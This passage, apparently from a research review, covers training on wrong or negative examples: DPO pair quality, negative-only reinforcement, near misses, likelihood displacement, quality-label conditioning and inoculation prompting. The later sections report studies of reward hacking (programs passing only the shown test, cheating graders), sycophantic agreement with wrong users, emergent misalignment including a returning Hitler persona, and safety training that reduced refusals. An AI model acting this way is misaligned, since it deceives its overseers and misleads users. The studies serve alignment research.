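This fits the idea that a model responds to what an error reveals about its author. On a hard problem, a well-meaning author might be wrong half the time and a saboteur always, so a wrong answer doubles the odds of sabotage. On an easy question that a well-meaning expert gets wrong 1 percent of the time, a wrong answer multiplies the odds by 100. Many errors would eventually point to sabotage in both cases, unless the author might simply lack ability. That could explain an honest but failed attempt at a solution, but is much less plausible for a fluent, knowledgeable answer that gets the essential point wrong.

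The kind of error also affected the character that emerged. Wang and colleagues compared absurdly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, with subtly wrong advice that contained more technical detail. The absurd advice more often led to satirical answers and activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction. The subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment overall. One would expect this if absurd advice resembles a joke and subtly wrong advice an attempt to mislead.

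Still, the human and synthetic answers differed in more than intent. Human writing is less like a model's own output, which seems to have caused much of the incoherence. Models trained on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly reworded were both more coherent and less misaligned. Zhang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after training on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most negative votes had a larger effect, but even the most popular ones caused some misalignment. Popular answers are unlikely to signal ill will, so some of the misalignment must have another cause.

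Carelessness is harder to separate from malice. An author who leaves security holes in every program, or gives reckless medical advice, might just not care. The models' later talk of harming people goes beyond carelessness, but much of their bad advice does not. Chandra and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison than the one between human and synthetic text, because the same Gemma model wrote both the honest attempts that failed and the solutions that were flawed on purpose. If models infer intent, the deliberately flawed solutions should change a student model's behavior outside mathematics more than the failed attempts do, but the study compared only their effects on accuracy.

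## Are good examples needed at all?

Two ways of training without good examples have worked in experiments, but mostly with models that already tended to give good answers. One is to train on preference pairs in which even the chosen answer is poor. The other is to drop the chosen answers and only penalize wrong ones.

### How good the chosen answer has to be

Geng and colleagues concluded that the chosen answer is good enough if it isn't much worse than what the model can already write, and that beyond that threshold the gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters most. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded almost the opposite, that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and the gap matters little. Both studies used DPO on the same 8B version of Tülu 3, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement.

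Pan and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2. They collected five answers to each prompt and had a reward model rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows results for some of the pairings. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares chat answers with those of a reference model. The table also gives the average score on four other tests, which cover general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and grade-school math.

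| Training pairs | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback: other tests | Open Assistant: AlpacaEval | Open Assistant: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 68.3 | 15.2 | 63.1 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 70.4 | 17.4 | 64.3 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 71.2 | 20.9 | 65.5 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 69.1 | 19.6 | 65.2 |

With UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. But a better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They first kept the chosen answers and swapped the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 points on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval score only from 28.4 to 29.2. When they kept the gap at about 3.5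 points and used chosen answers that scored 2.2 points higher, the AlpacaEval score rose by 8.7.

Several differences between the studies make their conclusions easier to reconcile. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain size. If most of Pan and colleagues' pairs were past that point, only the chosen answer could still make much difference. This is hard to check because the two studies measured gaps on different scales.

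The chosen answers also differed in quality between the two studies. When Pan and colleagues trained Tülu only to copy the best UltraFeedback answers, its AlpacaEval score rose to 35.8, almost as high as after training it to prefer the best answers over the worst. Those answers were evidently much better than Tülu's own by this measure, so it had a lot to gain from imitating them. Geng and colleagues deliberately used chosen answers that offered little or nothing to imitate.

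The results also depend on the test. AlpacaEval scores answers using a judge model, and a similar kind of model had ranked the training answers. On all four other tests, training on high over worst from UltraFeedback gave better results than training on best over high, even though the chosen answers were worse. With Open Assistant, training on best over high gave better results on three of the four. The evidence that the chosen answer matters more than the rejected one is therefore much clearer for chat quality than for knowledge or mathematics.

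Even the low-over-worst pairs from UltraFeedback doubled Tülu's AlpacaEval score, which supports the claim that a model can improve without good chosen answers. The same kind of pair from Open Assistant lowered the average on the other tests, mainly because instruction following fell from 74.3 to 66.5. The labels rank the answers against one another, not against Tülu's own, so these results don't show how good a chosen answer must be for training to help.

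Pan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. With unlimited data, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_c(y|x)/π_r(y|x)]^(1/β),

where π_c and π_r are the probabilities that answer *y* appears as the chosen and as the rejected answer. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_r cancels π_ref and the trained model becomes a copy of whatever produced the chosen answers. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers.

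But the same formula allows that when the rejected answers come from elsewhere. Suppose a model's answers are 30 percent poor, 30 percent fair and 40 percent good. The chosen answers come from a weak source, whose shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the rejected answers come from a weaker one, whose shares are 70, 20 and 10 percent. With β at 1, training on these pairs raises the model's share of good answers from 40 to 55 percent, although only 20 percent of the chosen answers are good. If the developer instead pairs the weak source's answers with the model's own, the share of good answers falls to 20 percent, so whether weak chosen answers help depends on the rejected answers they are paired with.

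Another of their theorems implies that DPO can't make a good answer more likely if that answer never appears in the data. The theorem assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a neural network, different answers depend on the same parameters, which is how a model could learn to write 81 headings from answers with two or three.

Earlier work also supports using good chosen answers. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, found that low-quality answers hurt DPO more than they hurt reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Discarding every pair whose chosen answer scored lower than the model's own answer to the same prompt improved the results. The study used Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. The discarded pairs resemble those that helped in the delta learning experiments, so such pairs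 may help when nothing better is available but hurt when mixed with better ones.

### What penalizing a wrong answer does

Without any chosen answers, training can only make wrong answers less likely, and the lost probability goes to other answers. Suppose a network gives each possible answer *v* a score z_v and turns the scores into probabilities:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over all answers *u*.

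The probability of a wrong answer *w* changes with its own score at a rate of π_w(1 − π_w) and with the score of another answer *v* at a rate of −π_w π_v. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use this to show that one step of penalizing *w* changes the scores by

- −η π_w(1 − π_w) for the wrong answer;
- +η π_w π_v for every other answer *v*,

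where η is the learning rate. Every alternative gets a boost proportional to the probability it already has. In a language model, this happens separately for each token.

The table shows how one large training step (η π_w = 1) that penalizes answer B affects two models that choose among four answers. Answer A is correct.

| Answer | Good prior: before | Good prior: after | Bad prior: before | Bad prior: after |
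|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 50% | 69% | 5% | 4% |
| B (wrong, penalized) | 30% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| C (wrong) | 15% | 15% | 50% | 69% |
| D (wrong) | 5% | 4% | 15% | 15% |

Both models receive the same penalty, which indicates only that B is wrong. The first model switches to A because it already assigned A the highest probability. The second assigns more probability to C and becomes even less likely to give the right answer. If a checker also penalizes C and D whenever they come up, the second model can still reach A by elimination, but only when there are few possible answers.

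The factor 1 − π_w also reduces the penalty on words to which the model gives high probability. This is useful because a wrong solution still contains many good words. For a word the model would write with 99 percent probability, π_w(1 − π_w) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a word it would write half the time. Penalties therefore fall mostly on the uncertain choices, where the mistake is more likely to be.

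### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether good examples are needed by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program checked the attempts. One version of the training used only the correct attempts and made them more likely, while another used only the wrong attempts and made them less likely.

The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with an even chance on every problem scores 50 percent with one attempt and 99.9 percent with ten, while a model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50 percent with any number of attempts. Pass@k at large *k* thus shows whether training has narrowed the range of solutions.

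| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With a single attempt, penalizing wrong answers worked almost as well as GRPO, and with many attempts it worked better. Training only on right answers reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. The AIME column for 256 attempts is weak evidence because AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The pattern on MATH is more reliable.

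If training could consider every possible answer, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones would change the model in exactly the same way. Rewarding right answers maximizes *P*, their total probability, and penalizing wrong ones minimizes 1 − *P*, which is equivalent. Wrong answers therefore don't contain more information than right ones. Both methods also depend on a checker that has the right answer, so although negative-only training includes no correct solutions, each penalty reflects the answer key.

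The results differ largely because training samples only a few attempts per problem. Rewarding an attempt makes it more likely and everything else less likely, including correct solutions that weren't sampled. Penalties end once the model stops making mistakes, but rewards continue even when every attempt is correct, so the model gradually settles on a few solutions.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points with coin-flip rewards, so an improvement over the untrained model shows little about the value of wrong answers. The comparison between training methods is more informative. The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a thinking mode, which the researchers turned off. After training on wrong answers alone, it solved 94.0 percent of the MATH problems in one attempt. Without this training but with thinking turned on, it had solved 94.5 percent. Penalizing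 wrong answers brought back an ability the model already had, while rewarding only right answers did not. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models with a strong prior.

### Near misses

A wrong example is more useful when it is almost right. Patrick Winston developed this idea in a 1970 thesis on how a program can learn concepts such as an arch from examples. A near miss is an example with a single fault, such as two upright blocks that support a third but touch each other. Because nothing else is wrong, the learner can tell that the uprights of an arch must not touch. If an example differs from a correct one in ten ways, any of 1,023 combinations of those differences could be at fault.

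Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested near misses on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then scored each option by

log (probability from the first copy) − log (probability from the second copy).

An option scores highly if it sounds more like a right answer than a wrong one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original Mistral 7B model answered 60.0 percent correctly. Fine-tuning on right answers alone raised this to 66.3 percent, and using both copies raised it to 81.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which added almost 15 points.

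Wrong options for the same question, such as "salt water" as an example of a compound, gave the best results. Wrong answers taken from other science questions helped less. Even unrelated phrases, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy to about 70 percent, though they contain no information about science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has.

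The method worked about as well when the untouched original model replaced the copy trained on right answers. The model still saw good examples, though, because the standard evaluation placed 25 correctly answered questions before each test question, so this result doesn't show that good examples are unnecessary. The second copy may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, regardless of the subject. This is a particular concern for the other test, HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 83.2 to 96.3 percent. A language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so a detector of machine-written text would score well. Because the method only ranks given options, the results also don't show whether a model would write better answers of its own.

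Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, applied the idea to written-out mathematics. They trained a Qwen model with a reversed reward that was high when the final answer was wrong but the reasoning looked convincing. They then used DPO to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning to prefer their own correct solutions over these plausible wrong ones. The table shows averages over seven tests, calculated from the individual scores because the paper's own averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

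| Model | After reinforcement learning | Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The plausible wrong answers mostly contained a false fact or a misused theorem inside coherent reasoning, while the ordinary ones tended to have more obvious logical flaws. Plausible wrong answers helped all three models, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Ordinary ones hurt all three, and the harm to the 3B model is the clearest result.

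Near-miss examples also need to be wrong. When Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that the final answer be wrong, DPO lowered the 7B model's average on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 27.0. The training presumably penalized some convincing solutions that were correct. Accurate labels matter more the closer wrong answers are to right ones.

### When the preferred answer loses too

Pairs of similar answers can also backfire when the labels are correct. DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and investigates which answers become more likely instead.

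In the simplest test, a model had to answer in one word whether it agreed with a statement, and it was trained on one prompt and one pair of words. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell just as sharply, but harmless variants such as lowercase "yes" gained the probability it lost.

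The explanation lies in how a network represents words. Each word has a vector W, and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. When training prefers word *c* over word *r*, the log-probability of any other word *z* changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_c − W_r),

apart from a constant that is the same for all other words. Suppose, for example, that the first number in each vector measures agreement and the second measures something that all short answers share. Let "Yes" be (1, 1), "No" be (−1, 1) and "Never" be (−1.2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (0.2, 0), a step toward agreement. The product is +0.2 for "Yes", −0.2 for "No" and −0.24 for "Never". "No" gains slightly on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains much more on both. (Training also changes the vectors of the two words themselves, which this example leaves out.)

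The step from "Never" to "No" continues to "Yes", which is the same kind of extrapolation that makes delta learning possible.

The effect can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write two answers to each harmful request in a set and trained it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and a Gemma model's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70 percent of the pairs were two refusals, and training lowered the probability of both refusals.

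The researchers developed a score that identifies the harmful pairs,

score = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c,

where H_c and H_r are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer. A high score means that the answers look similar to the network. When the team kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length), training no longer reduced the refusal rate but raised it.

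The advice to use near misses can still hold, because a near miss has to differ from the right answer in the respect that matters, and two refusals don't differ in whether the model refuses. Similar wording also doesn't imply similar internal activity. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. Two solutions that differ only in one theorem might read alike but produce quite different activity in the network, although the experiments with plausible wrong answers don't establish this.

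Some remedies change the loss instead of the data. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) points out that DPO can reach its lowest possible loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. A common fix adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. With typical settings, this term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. The model then mostly copies the chosen answers, so they have to be good, which removes the advantage of using weak pairs.

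Cho and colleagues instead replace the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture,

λ × (current probability) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's probability).

The mixture can't reach zero, so lowering the rejected answer's probability eventually brings no further benefit. For a single pair, the chosen answer provably keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability (half when λ is 0.5), as long as the loss falls at every step.

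A model can also become more likely to produce text that it was only ever penalized for. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, used DPO to penalize a small model, Pythia-160M, for producing certain passwords after the word "regular". The model then learned to produce 95 percent of those passwords after the word "reverse". At its peak, it also gave the other 5 percent, which it had only ever been penalized for, a per-token probability 13 percent higher than chance after "reverse".

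A whole password became about seven times as likely as a random guess, but with 16 tokens and 26 possibilities for each, it was still practically impossible to guess. The effect appeared in all eight runs but required special conditions, including freezing half of the network during part of training. The result shows that a model can store the content of an example it was trained to avoid and use it in another context.

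### What correct examples leave open

E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that even right examples aren't always enough to learn from. In his setting, somebody picks a set from a known list of candidates and shows the learner its members one at a time. The learner guesses the set after each example and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right guess. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts, no learner is guaranteed to succeed if the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite set.

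A simpler list shows the difficulty. Suppose the candidates are "the numbers from 1 to *n*" for every *n*, plus "all whole numbers". The learner sees 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it always guesses the smallest set that fits, it will never arrive at "all whole numbers". But if it guesses "all whole numbers" after seeing 100, the true set might be the numbers from 1 to 100, and no correct example would reveal the mistake. Wrong examples solve the problem because the learner can guess "all whole numbers" until somebody tells it that a number is not in the set, which leaves only finitely many candidates.

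Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied this to false statements by language models, with the set of all true statements as the unknown set. A detector sees true statements one at a time, can check which statements belong to each candidate set, and must eventually decide whether everything a model might produce is true. They proved that this is exactly as hard as Gold's problem. Detection is therefore impossible for most lists of candidates if the detector sees only true statements, but always possible if it also sees false ones labeled as false.

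Correct examples do suffice for some lists. If every candidate consists of the multiples of some number, the learner can take the greatest common divisor of the examples so far, which eventually equals that number. (Karbasi and colleagues give this list as an example of an impossible case, apparently by mistake.)

Generating true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a learner given only correct examples can always reach a point after which it produces only new, valid statements. It can do this by staying within a safe part of the set of valid statements, without finding out where the set ends. Finding where it ends requires wrong examples. These theorems assume perfect labels and unlimited time, so they don't show how many examples of either kind a real model needs.

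They also don't show that wrong examples are generally more informative. In the example with the numbers from 1 to *n*, wrong examples alone are enough, because the smallest excluded number reveals *n*. But if the candidates are "all numbers above *n*" and "no numbers at all", correct examples alone are enough, because the smallest one reveals the set. A learner that sees only wrong examples then can't tell whether any number is allowed.

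### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that wrong examples have a general advantage over good ones. What makes one answer better than another depends on the user, the situation and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. Prohibitions, such as not inventing a citation, are separate rules that someone can check one by one. Each new prohibition rules out more answers and never allows one that was ruled out before. After enough of them, Cheng claims, almost any remaining answer is acceptable. The paper supports this with Karl Popper's point that a single counterexample can refute a general claim, but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

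The argument is partly convincing for rules that a program or a person can state and check. A rule against inventing citations applies to many different answers, and checking it doesn't require deciding what the ideal answer is. People who compare answers also tend to favor answers that match their own views, and a clear rule about factual errors could reduce that bias.

However, a rejected answer is much less informative than a rule. It shows that something is wrong but not what, which is the problem near misses are meant to solve. Whether errors or good answers are fewer also depends on the task. A sum, for example, has one correct result and infinitely many wrong ones.

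Prohibitions can also depend on context, as with the insecure code written for a security class. If people judge the answers, asking them what is wrong with an answer rather than which answer is better won't necessarily remove their bias, because someone who likes answers that agree with them may also find fault with answers that don't.

Cheng presents no new experiments and relies partly on the success of training on wrong answers alone. That training used an answer key and models that were already good at mathematics, so its success doesn't show that prohibitions are easier to learn. Pan and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since improving the chosen answers helped more than changing the rejected ones. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training models to refuse harmful requests, a typical prohibition, made them comply more often. This is also a problem for Cheng's argument,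 although a method that labels each answer separately might have avoided the increase.

The claim that any answer that breaks no prohibition will be acceptable depends on how the model already tends to behave. An empty reply breaks none of the prohibitions. A model that already tends to be helpful will give a better answer, but it didn't learn to do that from the prohibitions. Cheng accepts part of this point and would still use preferences to teach helpfulness, creativity and tone.

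## Does marking an example as bad stop a model from copying it?

Penalizing a bad answer can make good ones less likely too. For example, training on pairs of refusals has made models refuse less. In an alternative called conditioning, a developer trains the model to copy every example, good or bad, with a label for its quality, then asks for the good kind when using the model. The model still learns the bad behavior, so the method depends on the labels to keep that behavior separate from the good behavior.

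### How a label separates good from bad

Suppose that in recordings of drivers approaching a junction, 30 percent brake early and 70 percent brake late. A judge labels 90 percent of the early-braking examples as good, but only 10 percent of the late-braking ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned to copy the examples with their labels will, when asked for good behavior, follow

π(a|s, good) = π(a|s) × P(good|s, a) / P(good|s).

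Here π(a|s) is how often action *a* occurs in the recordings, and the fraction divides the share of that action's examples labeled good by the share of all examples labeled good. In this case, 34 percent of all examples are labeled good (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). An ordinary clone brakes early 30 percent of the time, while a model asked for good behavior does so 79 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.9/0.34).

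The advantage shrinks if some of the labels are wrong.

| Labels flipped at random | Early braking when asked for good behavior |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 30% |

With half of the labels flipped, the label is unrelated to the action. The fraction equals 1 for both actions, and the model behaves like the ordinary clone. The same happens if the labels are accurate but the network doesn't use them. In the earlier experiments with zero, random and negated rewards, a policy conditioned on a desired score hardly responded to the rewards.

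The formula also implies that, with unlimited data, bad examples add nothing to the policy. It gives the frequency of each action among the examples labeled good, so a developer could discard the rest and get the same policy. With limited data, bad examples can still help because the same network learns from all the examples. For instance, a robot can learn to recognize a cup from a recording in which it drops one.

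In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber and, separately, Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed policies that take a desired reward as an input. To train these return-conditioned policies, each action is usually labeled with the total reward of the whole attempt, so a good action in a failed attempt gets a low label and a lucky mistake can get a high one. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues applied conditioning to language-model pretraining. They tagged passages as good or bad, then asked the trained model for the good kind.

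### Robots that ask for better-than-expected actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a study from the company Physical Intelligence, labeled the individual actions within each attempt. The label depends on the action's advantage, which here means how much better it turned out than expected. (In contrastive preference learning, the comparison was with acting optimally.)

A robot attempts a task many times, and people record which attempts succeed. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as taking a very long time. Suppose this network predicts 100 more steps, and 30 steps later it predicts 50 more. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the advantage is 100 − 30 − 50 = 20. If the robot has instead dropped something and the network predicts 90 more steps, the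 advantage is −20.

During training, actions that score above a threshold are labeled with the text "Advantage: positive" and the others with "Advantage: negative". When the robot is in use, it always gets the positive label. Labeling actions individually can separate the good parts of a failed attempt from the bad ones. If a robot grinds coffee correctly and then spills it, only the actions around the spill need a negative label.

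Amin and colleagues also leave the label out at random during training, so that the network learns how the robot behaves both with and without it. They can then strengthen the effect of the label with

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × [π(a|s, good) / π(a|s)]^β.

Setting β to 1 gives ordinary conditioning. In the junction example, raising β to 2 increases early braking from 79 to 97 percent. This calculation needs the bad examples because they show what distinguishes good actions from the rest. The researchers normally kept β at 1 because high values can make a robot move aggressively.

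The starting model had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. After further training that included the robot's own attempts, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every main task except folding varied laundry. At folding varied laundry and making espresso, it completed more than twice as many jobs per hour as a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and failed about half as often.

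In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The robot's own attempts, with feedback on which had succeeded, were enough to correct a specific mistake. But those attempts included successes, so the robot was not learning from failures alone.

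The failures helped train the value function, which needs examples of failure. It is less clear how much the policy gained from copying them with a negative label. On the same robot data, the labeled policy folded much more laundry per hour than one trained with advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions little weight. But the weighted policy started from a model whose earlier training had not used labels, and none of the main comparisons removed only the failures.

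Other robotics groups have taken up the method. *ExToken* (2026), which proposes more structured exploration for robots, describes it as a way to use poor attempts without the usual reinforcement learning updates. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, adapts it as a baseline, with a separate value network for each task. That version labels the 30 percent of moments with the highest advantages as positive, so some actions get a positive label even if the robot does badly throughout.

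Some labels also depend on trust in experts. Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as positive because they assume experts always correct the robot well, but they acknowledge elsewhere that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

### Asking for the fault during training

Quality labels require somebody to judge each example, while inoculation prompting requires only a description of the fault. Developers add a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts, train the model on the flawed answers, and leave the request out when they use the model. Two teams tested the idea at about the same time and published papers under the same main title.

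In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often still in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

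The method also worked when only some of the examples had the unwanted trait. After training on half Spanish and half French answers, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow training on narrow bad examples. They trained models on insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in their grading, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it when the instruction was absent, so someone who wanted secure code would need an instruction aimed at the insecure code itself.

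Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn a useful skill from flawed examples without learning the flaw. The last column of the table shows how closely an instruction's ability to produce the unwanted behavior before training matched its ability to prevent that behavior afterward.

| Model | Wanted skill | Unwanted behavior in the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
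| Mixtral | Writing programs | Passing only the test shown in the prompt | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users who are wrong | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Insulting people | 0.69 |

The programming test also included Qwen 2 7B, trained entirely on programs that cheated. With two of the four inoculation instructions, it wrote correct programs more often than before training and cheated less than when trained without inoculation. It apparently still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the cheating programs.

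The wording mattered a lot. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave". Early tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

The method has also been useful outside small experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat on tasks.

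### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behavior unsurprising, so the model has less to learn from it. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.001 without an instruction to do so and 0.99 with one. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of the demonstrated choice in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability. The push toward Spanish is therefore proportional to 0.999 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. If the examples are also in capital letters, which the instruction doesn't mention, the capitals are still surprising and the model learns to use them.

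The correlations in the table fit this account, and so does an experiment by Tan and colleagues. They taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. But a similar association between a character called Alice and capital letters had a much weaker effect.

The other explanation is that the model does learn the bad behavior but associates it with the instruction, which is absent in normal use. If so, inoculation is a form of conditioning in which the developer leaves out the bad label when the model is used, whereas the robots' developers add a good label.

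Critics argue that any fixed prompt could produce part of the effect. If every training example starts with the same sentence, the model may learn to show its new habits, good and bad, mainly after that sentence. In replications based on the two papers, irrelevant prompts, such as one introducing the model as a perfume designer, weakened some learned traits in five of seven settings, but had the opposite effect in the Spanish and capitals setting.

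The replications also replaced the single inoculation instruction with many rewordings. This usually restored some of the wanted behavior but often brought back some of the unwanted behavior too. The fixed wording therefore caused part of the effect, but probably not all of it, because both original papers found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. Even the critics conclude that where inoculation works well, most of the effect is real.

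### Leaks through similar prompts

Dubiński and colleagues found that when a model ties bad behavior to an instruction, similar instructions can bring it back. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with harmless ones. Telling the model to be honest and direct produced misaligned answers, but the same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

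They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of ten models, this cut the rate at which the model called itself Hitler from 31 percent to 1 percent or less. But when they put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. The persona also returned often when they told the models to be funny while roleplaying, or even never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation instruction, about well-known people from the 20th century, the persona returned only when the prompt was very similar to the instruction.

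Leaks were less common when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set with the instruction that had produced it. When they repeated that instruction in the test, 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to other questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. Harmless and opposite versions of the instruction no longer triggered misalignment after GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. This fits the idea that a model learns less from unsurprising examples, since the instruction already made GPT-4.1's own wrong answers likely. Training on its own answers also helped a DeepSeek model, but not the Qwen model.

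### Two proposed repairs

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave without the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose adding examples that do. They assume that most of the data show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as useful financial terminology in harmful advice, but that 5 percent of the examples are clean. Their method gives the clean examples varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training examples. All other examples get the inoculation instruction.

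In six settings, this reduced leaks more than ordinary inoculation did and, on average, preserved more of the wanted trait. The extra clean examples were only part of the reason, because the results were worse when the researchers repeated those examples just as often but added the inoculation instruction to them.

The model still showed the unwanted trait when given the inoculation instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made the trait less common by pairing the instruction with some clean answers during training, and it declined roughly in proportion as the share of clean answers rose from zero to half. The formula for conditioning predicts this result if the model simply copies whatever usually follows the instruction.

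Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. They first train the adapter to show only the unwanted trait. Then they freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed examples with the first still attached. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less toward learning it. After training, they remove the first adapter and keep only the second.

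An adapter can also handle behavior that no prompt can produce. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained on French text in a cipher it did not know. Ordinary inoculation failed because the model couldn't use the cipher on request. With the adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers contained no unencrypted French.

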